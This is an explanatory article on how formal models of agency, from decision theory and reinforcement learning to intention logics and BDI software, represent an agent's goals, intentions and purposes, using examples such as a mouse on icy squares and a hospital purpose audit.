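# Purpose and intention as a variable in formal models of agency

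## Goals, intentions and purposes, and what it takes to make them a variable

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The model sets out what the agent can observe, what it can do and what its actions bring about. It usually also needs a term for what the agent is trying to achieve, since another agent with the same options might well act differently. Economists, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists define this term in very different ways, and they disagree about whether it represents anything inside the agent.

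*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of sliding to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, most people would say that it did so to get the cheese. What would a model of the mouse have to include to represent that fact?

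A record of the mouse's movements and all their effects isn't enough to determine what the mouse is after. Going right gets it both cheese and cold paws, and whatever makes it true that the mouse is after the cheese has to distinguish the cheese from the cold paws. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, make the same point with smoking, which causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs. A causal model has an arrow from smoking to each effect, and the two arrows look alike, though people smoke for the pleasure and not for the tar.

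### Goal, desire, intention and purpose

A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, toward which an agent directs its behaviour. A desire is weaker, because it may never lead to action. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a person wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a trip to the dentist, but doesn't set off until they intend to go. Another example there illustrates an argument of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Larry goes to Gus the Barber for a haircut, but he might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus has one. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so a list of Larry's desires doesn't show that he went for the haircut.

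An intention is either what an agent has committed itself to doing or the outcome it acts to bring about. Purpose is the broadest of these terms, covering both the end for which someone acts and the end that a system serves without representing it. For example, a thermostat has the purpose of keeping a room comfortable, though no part of the thermostat represents comfort.

"Intention" needs more care than the other terms because people use it in three ways. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe set them out at the start of the book that, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (1998), founded the contemporary philosophy of action. An agent can do something intentionally. For example, a mouse moves right intentionally when it steps that way, but not when it chose left and slid right. An agent can also intend to do something later, even before taking any step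 towards it, as when a reviewer means to review a book she hasn't opened. Finally, an agent can act with an intention, which answers the question "what for?", as when the mouse goes right with the intention of getting the cheese.

A person can do something intentionally without acting with the intention of doing it. In the best-known example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm up and down, working a pump that fills a house's water supply. The water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people inside. If we ask him why he is moving his arm, then why he is pumping, and so on, each answer describes the same action in a wider setting. Millgram's *The Intention of Intention* (2026) compares the result to a set of Russian dolls. Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but is only pumping for his wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention*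 (2009) counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm.

Anscombe didn't think the word "intention" was ambiguous. She took the temptation to speak of different senses as a sign that nobody understood the concept very well, and philosophers have been trying to unify the three uses since. Most now start from intention as a mental state and explain the other uses by it, while a minority, closer to Anscombe, start from the action in progress. People who build models have generally not waited for philosophers to agree. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for artificial agents and explicitly limits the definition to the intention with which an agent acts. That seems the right way to proceed, but the drawback is that two formal definitions of "intention" may describe different things and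 so not be rivals.

One might also doubt that a mouse has intentions at all, as Davidson did. He argued that acting for a reason requires beliefs, and that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which he thought animals lacked. Few philosophers now defend this kind of scepticism. In a passage quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), Anscombe wrote that animals can have intentions "though lacking any distinct expression of intention", and gave the example of a cat stalking a bird. If she was right, the mouse may well have an intention but cannot tell anyone what it is.

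### The formal vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can observe. The mouse on the ice sees nothing before it moves, so its policy is one number, the probability of going right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a mouse that first sees which side the cheese is on, so its policy takes two numbers, one for each side.

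A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Give the mouse 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. The expected utility of an action is then the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

- choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
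- choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that prefers higher expected utility goes right every time.

Most agents choose more than once, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In a longer corridor, the state consists of where the mouse and the cheese are, and the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, not on how the mouse got there. If the mouse can't see the state but can only smell which direction the cheese is in, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the policy may have to draw on everything the mouse has smelled and done so far. Utility can then depend on the whole course of events. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses MDPs to define an "intention quotient" for judging after the fact whether an autonomous system that did harm had acted with intent.

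A structural causal model does a different job. It is a set of variables with equations that say how each one comes from the others and from outside chance. For the mouse on the ice, call its choice D, its final position X and its success U. Chance decides whether the mouse slips and where the cheese lies. The equations are short:

- X = D if the mouse keeps its footing, and the opposite side if it slips
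- U = 1 if X is the square with the cheese, and 0 if it isn't

An intervention is a change from outside that fixes a variable or replaces its equation. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square fixes X, so D no longer affects it. Spreading sand on the ice replaces the equation for X with X = D. Intervening differs from observing. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, while making smoke with a machine does not. When an intervention affects an agent's situation, the result also depends on whether the agent knows about the change. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two expected utilities swap. A mouse that has learned of the move over repeated trials will switch to the left, and a mouse that hasn't will keep choosing the right and get the cheese 30% of the time.

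A counterfactual is about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the mouse chose to go right, didn't slip and ate the cheese. Would it have eaten if it had chosen left? To answer this, we first use what happened to infer the chance events, which are that the mouse didn't slip and the cheese was on the right. We then hold those events fixed, set D to left and run the equations again. The mouse ends up on the left, where there is no cheese, so the answer is no. This is a stronger result than the 0.30 above, which averages over whether the mouse slips on the ice and where the cheese is.

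None of these equations represents a goal. U is a variable for whether the mouse got the cheese, and a variable for cold paws could be added with the same status. A causal influence model distinguishes them by marking some variables as decisions and others as utilities. D is marked as a decision, so it has no equation until a policy supplies one. U is marked as a utility, and the variable for cold paws stays unmarked.

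One answer to the opening question is that the model needs a label, and much of the formal work on agents relies on this answer. But the modeller chose the label. Someone else could mark the cold paws as the utility instead of the cheese without changing any equation for how the world responds to the mouse. If one labelling is right and the other wrong, something about the mouse has to make it so.

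### Three demands

For a goal to be a variable of the mouse, and not just a note by the modeller, it should meet three conditions. It should be well defined (it has one value given all the facts), observable (someone can find that value) and updatable (there is a rule for how the value changes).

A thermostat's setting easily meets the requirements for a variable. When the dial is set to 20 °C, the setting has one value. A Fahrenheit dial would read 68, but that is the same setting in other units, much as doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change what the agent prefers. Anyone can read the setting, and turning the dial changes it.

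Even so, the dial is a slightly odd model of a goal. Its setting is definite, but whether that setting is the thermostat's goal depends on the wiring, and perhaps on the people who did the wiring. Levine imagines wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room drops below the dial's setting of 20, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent because it would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, since designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

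We can't set the mouse's goal directly, and it isn't obvious that the goal is even well defined. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would chase a replacement, and whether it wants to eat now or would go for cheese it could only eat later. Perhaps it just wants to stop being hungry. A goal can be described as a list of conditions, and one can always add another without changing how the mouse on the ice behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too quick, since experiments could answer several of their questions by swapping the cheese, delaying it, or putting it in another grid. But each experiment settles only the question it was built for, and there are always more questions.

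Goals are even harder to observe. If there is no cheese in the grid, all paths are equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. If there is cheese, a mouse that goes left might dislike it, or might want it and be wrong about where it is. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Researchers can estimate the goals of real animals numerically if they first limit which goals they consider. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) describes an experiment in which animals smelled an odour and then poked their noses to the left or right for a liquid. The researchers wrote the goal as a weighted sum of a few quantities, one of them the difference between right and left pokes, and looked for the weights that best fitted each animal's record. They compared the results with the same fit on simulated animals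 that chose at random. This method gives a definite value, but only within the family of goals the researchers chose beforehand, and it would also assign weights to an animal pursuing a goal outside that family.

We can ask people what they intend, which helps, but Anscombe didn't think the man at the pump in her example could settle what he intended just by announcing it.

Suppose the mouse eats until it is full and walks away from the cheese. If its goal was the cheese, it has dropped the goal. If its goal was to avoid hunger, the goal hasn't changed and the mouse has achieved it for now. We can't write a rule for updating the goal without first deciding which goal the mouse had, so a goal that isn't well defined also fails the other two demands.

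The main proposals define the variable in different ways. Economists and many AI researchers write the goal as a utility function and model the agent as choosing whatever policy maximises its expected value. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle what an agent will do in a way that desires cannot, and on that view the variable is a commitment that the agent stores and acts on. A third group models the agent on a thermostat and writes the goal as a set point or, in a more recent version from neuroscience, as a prediction that the agent acts to make true. Ward and colleagues use a counterfactual test, by which the mouse goes right in order to get the cheese if it would have no reason to prefer the right once going left was also guaranteed to bring the cheese. Compagno and Zennaro, drawing on Anscombe, represent an intention as a special kind of intervention on the causal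 system and deny that it is another causal variable. Daniel Dennett held that an observer may credit the mouse with a goal to the extent that doing so helps to predict what the mouse will do, and MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a formula.

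## The goal as a function to be maximised

The expected-utility calculation that favoured going right used only the mouse's beliefs about the ice and the cheese, and the utility it assigned to getting the cheese. Decision theorists hold that only an agent's beliefs and utilities bear on what it should choose. Levine illustrates the difference between the two with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with the right goal, the drone may set the pizza down in traffic if its map is wrong.

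If beliefs and utilities already determine the best action, a third variable for intention adds nothing useful. An intention to take that action is redundant, and an intention to take a different one makes the agent do worse by its own standards. Bratman replied that agents with little time to think need settled intentions they can act on without recalculating the best action each time.

### What the utility theorem proves

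This view would be arbitrary if utilities were just numbers that a modeller made up. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that they can come from the agent's preferences among gambles, provided that the preferences meet four conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the conditions with apples, bananas and chocolate. For a mouse they look like this:

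- Completeness: given any two gambles, the mouse prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers cheese to seeds and seeds to crumbs, it prefers cheese to crumbs.
- Independence: if it prefers cheese to seeds, it also prefers a coin flip between cheese and nothing to a coin flip between seeds and nothing. The same goes for a biased coin, and for any third outcome in place of nothing.
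- Continuity: if it ranks cheese above seeds and seeds above nothing, then some gamble between cheese and nothing is exactly as good to it as seeds for certain.

We can use continuity to find the utilities. If we set the utility of cheese at 1 and of nothing at 0, and the mouse is indifferent between getting seeds for certain and a 0.6 chance of cheese, then seeds have a utility of 0.6. By independence, the mouse is also indifferent when we replace the seeds in any gamble with a 0.6 chance of cheese. Swaps like this reduce every gamble to an overall chance of cheese, which is the gamble's expected utility. The converse also holds, since anything that maximises expected utility meets all four conditions. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

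The theorem shows that the mouse acts as if it had a utility function, not that its brain contains one or that it calculates anything. Because we built the utilities out of the preferences, it would be circular to explain the preferences by the utilities.

The theorem does not show that real agents meet its conditions. Some people have no preference between, say, an increase in justice and an increase in mercy, which isn't the same as being indifferent. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways in which human choices depart from the theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that an agent can have a goal without pursuing it well, so erratic behaviour doesn't prove that the goal itself is irrational. That seems right, but it means we can't simply infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

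The theorem also does not determine how preferences should change or what counts as an outcome. A modeller who can describe outcomes freely enough can represent any behaviour as maximising some function.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a reward. This reward hypothesis goes beyond what the utility theorem establishes. A utility function can assign a value to a whole history at once, but a reward arrives step by step, and in the standard set-up it is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

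Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They take a goal to be a preference among probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the preferred distribution. If the preferences meet the four conditions above, every history can be assigned a utility. The reward for each step is then simply the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, though computing it may require remembering the entire history.

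To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The condition says that this may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that, for every step t and history h,

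u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If the discount factor γ is always 1, the agent just adds up its rewards. If γ is a constant below 1, earlier rewards count for more. If γ(t) is 0, nothing that happens after t matters, as at the end of a game. So the reward hypothesis holds for only some goals.

Some goals with constraints cannot be represented by a reward. Suppose a mouse wants as much food as possible, provided that it gets at least 1 unit of water on average. It prefers a field with 2 units of food and 1 of water to a field with 6 of food and no water. Mixing each field half and half with a stream that has 3 units of water and no food gives an average of 1 unit of food and 2 of water for the first mixture, and 3 of food and 1.5 of water for the second. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the mouse now prefers the second. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no reward can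 represent the mouse's preferences.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the goals of living things have this form. The problem arises when a drive sets a minimum, not when there are simply several drives, since a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. The argument works only if the minimum applies to an average, but a mouse dies of thirst because of the water it actually drank. A utility function can handle that by giving a very low value to every history with too little water.

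### Always moving in the same direction

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even when a designer knows which policies are acceptable, there isn't always a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction the agent chooses.

A maze with two junctions shows why. Whichever way the mouse turns at the first junction, it arrives at the second, and whichever way it turns there, it comes back to the first. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and b(L) and b(R) the rewards at the second. With a discount factor γ, one lap of the maze is worth:

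- always left: a(L) + γb(L)
- always right: a(R) + γb(R)
- left, then right: a(L) + γb(R)
- right, then left: a(R) + γb(L)

The first two lines have the same total as the last two. If the reward makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal, each with the highest possible value V, then the values of the two mixed policies also add up to 2V. Neither value can exceed V, so both equal V, and the mixed policies are optimal too. An optimal policy in an MDP chooses the best action state by state, so if left and right are both best at each junction, the choice at one junction doesn't restrict the choice at the other.

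This argument relies on the mouse passing both junctions whatever it does. If the mouse instead starts in the middle of a corridor and always goes left, it never sees the squares on the right, so a reward function can penalise turning back. But no reward function can separate "always left" from a policy that goes left everywhere except on some square the mouse never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this failure against the reward hypothesis, because the two policies produce identical histories and a preference between them isn't about anything that happens. They do count the two-junction failure, which violates their fifth condition because the designer wants a second left after a left turn but a second right after a right turn.

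Such failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies within a set became less alike. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This makes it harder to identify an agent's goal with its reward, because we'd expect the goal to stay the same when the agent moves to a new environment.

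None of this refutes expected utility theory, because the task is a problem only for a reward that ignores the past. A utility function that gives 1 to every history in which all the turns match, and 0 to every other history, meets the four original conditions and expresses the task perfectly.

### Rewards with a memory

The obvious repair is to add memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a machine that runs alongside the environment and has a finite number of internal states. Certain events move the machine between states, and the reward it gives depends on which state it is in. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and switches to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the office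 only if the machine is in the "has coffee" state. If the robot breaks a decoration, the machine shuts down and gives no further reward.

The reward for entering the office depends on the past, so it isn't Markov in the robot's position alone, but it is Markov in the position and the machine's state together. A robot that can see both can use ordinary learning methods. The two-junction task takes four machine states: no turn yet, only left turns so far, only right turns so far, and failed. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every turn until the mouse breaks the pattern, so the two consistent policies get more reward than the mixed ones. But a finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a goal that depends on exactly how many times the mouse has visited a square.

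Another option is to write the task as a sentence in linear temporal logic, which adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The mouse's task becomes "always left or always right". Each history makes the sentence true or false, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true. This is compact, but unlike a reward machine, it cannot give a higher reward for a better delivery.

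Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They proved that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't, and argue that no method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that agents plan directly from explicit goals and constraints instead of reward, partly because reward maximisation makes their plans hard to interpret.

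A goal can be written in many notations. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to separate the notation from its meaning. A reward function is like a sentence, and the preferences it stands for are like the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they stand for the same preferences. This distinction helps make a goal well defined because it shows which differences between reward functions to ignore.

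Abel and Ho also give a good reason to keep the goal separate from the behaviour. A rat might want a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the big piece and a small pink one, and each goal has its own best path. If we average the two paths, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if we combine the goals before planning, it collects all three.

### Goals as programs

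People often set themselves stranger goals than getting through a maze. One man, for example, set out to park in every space of his supermarket's car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such a goal is a short program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score.

To test the idea, researchers asked people online to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. They translated the 98 games left after exclusions by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and some add a set-up or an ending. An interpreter turns each program into a kind of reward machine and scores a player's moves.

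The programs shared many parts. Of 126 distinct structures, the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once. The proposed games also reflected common sense, with players throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents new games. It scores each candidate on 89 features, using weights learned by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them, and searches for varied programs with high scores. A second group of 100 people made 892 evaluations of human and computer-made games, rating each game on seven five-point scales. The ratings showed no significant difference on any scale between human games and computer-made games of the same general type. Computer-made games of new types were rated about 1.4 points less human-like and 1 point less fun to play than human games. The raters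 often disagreed with one another, so the study could have missed small differences.

The results show that programs can capture a wide range of goals and that people build new goals out of familiar parts. They are weaker evidence that goals in general are programs, because the instructions required every game to have a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can have a score, since one can always award a point for achieving it. But they admit they don't know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They also left out games that would have taken too much interpretation to translate, and those may be the games the theory fits worst.

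### Auditing for a purpose

A designer can choose a reward, but an auditor has to work out what someone else was trying to achieve. For example, US privacy law lets hospital staff use medical records for treatment and a few other purposes, but not for gossip. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) wanted software that could check a hospital's logs against such rules, so they needed a definition of acting for a purpose. They define an action as being for a purpose if and only if the agent performs it as part of a plan for furthering that purpose, even if the action fails.

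In the formal version, the purpose is the reward function of a Markov decision process (MDP), and a plan for the purpose is an optimal policy. In one example, a physician takes an X-ray. With probability 0.9 he can make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise he has to send the record to a specialist practice, which makes a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12. The physician owns the specialist practice, so an auditor may suspect that he refers patients for the money.

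Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and he sent the record anyway. The detour delays the diagnosis by one step, which lowers its value from 10.8 to 9.72 with a discount factor of 0.9. Nobody planning only for treatment would have sent the record, so the auditor has found a violation.

In an ordinary MDP, once the practice has failed to find an answer, a policy that keeps sending the record forever still counts as optimal, because sending it again doesn't change the total reward. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a "stop" action and rule out policies that keep acting when stopping would have been just as good.

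Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. Sending the record was best for the patient, but a physician who only wanted the fee would have sent it too, so the log would be the same in both cases. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes prove that someone broke a rule of the form "only for treatment", but can practically never prove that someone obeyed it. The reverse holds for a rule of the form "not for profit". If nobody planning for profit would have produced the log, the physician obeyed the rule. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

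The physician may want both the diagnosis and the fee. We can put both into one utility function, and the referral will maximise it. But we can't tell from the function which of the two he made the referral for.

To find out whether their definition matches ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 207 people and analysed the answers of the 187 who had read the questions carefully enough. Each person read four stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The case worker's only goal is either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the treatment either succeeds or fails. The hospital's policy allows sharing only for the purpose of treatment.

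| Case worker's goal | Treatment | Said sharing was for treatment | Said case worker obeyed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | succeeds | 99% | 97% |
| Treat the patient | fails | 98% | 95% |
| Cut costs | succeeds | 23% | 24% |
| Cut costs | fails | 20% | 17% |

The plan had an enormous effect on participants' answers, and the result had very little. This is strong evidence against earlier auditing methods, which seem to have flagged any action that didn't further the allowed purpose. But the stories stated the plan outright, which may have prompted participants to consider it. About a fifth of participants also said that sharing was for treatment when the case worker only wanted to cut costs. Some explained that someone planning for treatment would have done the same thing. This is not the definition Tschantz and colleagues set out to test, but it is very close to what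 their software checks, since the software has no access to anyone's plan.

The survey supports the idea that purposes depend on plans, but not the further assumption that the plans are optimal, because none of the stories mentioned how good the plan was. Tschantz and colleagues concede that an MDP sets an unrealistically high standard for people. If a physician sends off a clear X-ray because he is tired and has misread it, the software reports the same violation as if he had done it for the fee.

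## The intention as a stored commitment

Decision theorists see no need for intentions when beliefs and utilities pick out a best action, but sometimes no single action is best. Suppose a commuter has two equally good roads to work. More thought won't help her choose, so at breakfast she settles on the coast road. She still thinks the roads are equally good, but she now has an intention, so she can promise to drop off a parcel along the way and doesn't compare the roads again when she gets into the car.

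Bratman used choices of this kind in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) to argue that an intention is a mental state in its own right, not a combination of beliefs and desires. One reply is that the commuter has only gained a belief that she will take the coast road. But people expect to do many things they don't intend, such as oversleeping. Another reply is that a fixed rule could replace the intention. If she always took whichever road came first in the alphabet, she could predict her choice without storing anything. This second reply seems right. The example shows that her beliefs and desires leave something out, but not that the missing part has to be an intention.

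Bratman's argument from limited time and attention is more convincing. Suppose a traveller intends to fly home on Sunday. Her intention settles when she will leave, and it rules out a dinner that evening before she has weighed how much she would enjoy it. She also has to work out how to get to the airport, but she can put that off until Saturday because her plan is only partial. A desire to fly home does none of this, since she could want both to fly home and to go to the dinner. Someone who could recalculate the best plan for her whole life at every moment might not need intentions, but nobody can do that. The drawback of relying on them is that the traveller will sometimes dismiss an option she would have preferred.

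### How Cohen and Levesque define an intention

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque express Bratman's theory in formal logic. They treat belief and goal as basic and define intention in terms of them.

Their logic describes a state of mind with possible worlds, each of which is one complete course of events. Take a patient who has a decayed tooth but no toothache. Her beliefs leave many worlds open, including some in which a dentist fills the tooth and some in which she loses it. She chooses the worlds with the filling. The definitions then go in three steps:

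- GOAL(p): p is true in every world that the agent has chosen.
- P-GOAL(p), a persistent goal: the agent believes that p is false now, has the goal that p be true later, and keeps this goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.
- INTEND(a), for an action a: the agent has a persistent goal of having done a, right after believing that it was about to do a.

The term "goal" is broader here than in ordinary use. The patient chooses only among worlds she thinks possible, so anything she thinks inevitable is true in all of them and counts as a goal. At midnight, even the next sunrise counts as a persistent goal. The third step narrows the definition by requiring an action of her own.

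The clause about belief rules out accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man on his way to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He has killed the man he meant to kill but hasn't carried out his intention, because a moment earlier he didn't believe he was about to kill anyone.

The patient can drop her intention if she comes to believe that she has had the filling or that she never will. Cohen and Levesque also let an intention depend on a reason, so if she intends to have the filling because of an X-ray and the clinic tells her that it mixed up the X-rays, she can drop the intention. She can't drop it just because she has lost interest. The utility theorem has no rules about when an agent may drop an intention.

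The computer scientist Munindar Singh found that the definitions have some strange consequences, several of which Creel (2005) reviews in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. A persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is false now, so a carpenter who has just hit a nail, and believes he has, can't intend to hit it again. Singh also objected to a theorem stating that persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions, because the conditions don't require the agent to try. Creel repairs the theory with new definitions and an extra operator for the fulfilment of the agent's expectations.

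### A filling without the pain

A dental patient who expects a filling to hurt intends to have the filling, but surely she doesn't intend the pain. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in their lecture notes to introduce the side-effect problem, or package deal problem. A theory of intention should let an agent foresee a result of its action without intending it.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the pain is one of her goals because it occurs in every world she has chosen. Whether she intends it depends on whether that goal is persistent. Suppose that before the appointment she hears about a new anaesthetic that makes fillings painless. She gladly gives up the goal of being in pain, though she hasn't been in pain yet and still thinks she could be. She couldn't do that if the goal were persistent, so she never intended the pain, which is the result Cohen and Levesque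 wanted.

Now suppose that nobody tells her about the anaesthetic. She expects pain all week, until the drill starts and it hurts. Before the appointment she believes that she isn't in pain, every world she has chosen contains pain later, and she keeps this goal until she believes that she is in pain. The pain therefore meets every condition for a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque's longer definition of intending an outcome, rather than an action, requires the agent to expect that something it does will bring the outcome about, and she expects that too.

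So under this definition, whether she intends the pain depends on whether she happens to hear about an anaesthetic. It should depend on whether she would have given up the pain if she'd had the chance. A definition that looks only at actual events can't capture this, though definitions based on causal models can.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, avoid the difficulty by treating belief, desire and intention (BDI) as three separate basic notions. Intentions get their own set of worlds, and not all of these have to include pain, even if the patient believes that fillings hurt. The drawback is that the logic no longer explains what an intention is and only restricts how intentions can combine with beliefs and desires.

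### What a program stores

The same three notions give programmers a way to organise software. A typical BDI program stores a list of beliefs about the present situation, a queue of new events, a library of ready-made plans and a set of intentions. Each intention is a stack of plans that the program has started but not finished. Suppose such a program runs a household robot called Bobby, a character from van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*. One cycle, following a scheme that Rao and Georgeff published in later papers, goes roughly like this:

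1. The program reads the new events and updates its beliefs. Someone has asked for dinner at 7 pm, so it has a new goal.
2. It searches the library for plans that serve this goal and whose conditions hold according to its beliefs. It finds one for cooking pasta and another for ordering pizza.
3. It chooses the pasta and stores that plan as an intention.
4. It picks one of its stored intentions and carries out the next step. The first step of the pasta plan is to have the ingredients, which is itself a goal, so this goes into the queue. In the next cycle the program will look for a shopping plan and put it on top of the pasta plan.
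5. It removes any intention that has succeeded or that it believes to be impossible.

The program reads its beliefs in step 2 and its intentions in step 4. To filter options as Bratman described, it would also have to read its intentions in step 3 and reject any plan that conflicts with them. Simple versions skip this check, so they can adopt two plans that need the kitchen at the same time.

The hospital auditor trying to work out why a physician had sent a record would find the question much easier to answer about a BDI program. The program stores the step "send the record" on top of the plan it belongs to, and anyone with access to its memory can look up that plan. The intention is definite and observable, and the program has a rule for changing it.

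The intention an auditor reads in a program differs slightly from the one the logicians defined, though. No part of the program corresponds to the logic's sets of possible worlds. In the logic, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real program could work out. Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, not as something for agents to reason with. A given program must still be proved to meet the specification, and some programs don't meet it. Rao and Georgeff's "single-minded" agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. AgentSpeak, a programming language that grew out of their work, lets a program drop a whole intention when it gets stuck, even if another plan would have worked.

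Both sides have produced useful things. An early BDI system, the Procedural Reasoning System, was first applied to fault detection on the Space Shuttle, and Cohen and Levesque's theory influenced software for teams of agents. But the formal side has been hard. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009), by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, uses the heading "The road to hell" for its section on the elements of a formal theory of intention.

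### Intentions as database entries

According to van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, Shoham thought that a theory of intention needs a standard to be judged by, which could be how people think, how they deal with one another, or how well the theory helps in building things. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), he took up the engineering problem of how a database should store the stream of beliefs and intended actions that a planner produces, so that they remain consistent. The planner's workings can stay unknown.

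Three versions of a robot called Bobby all store their commitments, but none can check whether those commitments fit together, and each fails as a result. The first drops whatever it is doing when it gets a new order, so it never finishes anything. The second leaves each task until the last moment, reaches the shop just after closing time and comes home without the food. The third keeps a timetable but can't rearrange it. When someone tells it at noon to clean the house, it spends three hours cleaning and misses its 2 pm shopping trip, so there is no food for dinner.

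In Shoham's scheme an intention is just a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, list his three conditions:

- If one intended action comes right after another, the results of the first can't conflict with what the second requires.
- An agent that intends an action can't believe that the requirements for it will fail to hold.
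- An agent that intends an action believes that its results will follow.

The second condition is deliberately weak. Bobby may plan a dinner for friends without knowing they will come, as long as he doesn't believe they won't. Bratman required more, since he thought a rational agent must also work out in time how to achieve its ends.

Beliefs that depend on an intention need separate treatment. Bobby believes that dinner will be ready at seven because he intends to cook it. If the database stored this belief as an ordinary fact, the planner might treat cooking as unnecessary. Van Zee and Doder therefore distinguish strong beliefs, which don't depend on any intention, from weak beliefs, which follow once the database adds the intentions. Bobby's belief about dinner is weak, so he loses it if he gives up his intention to cook.

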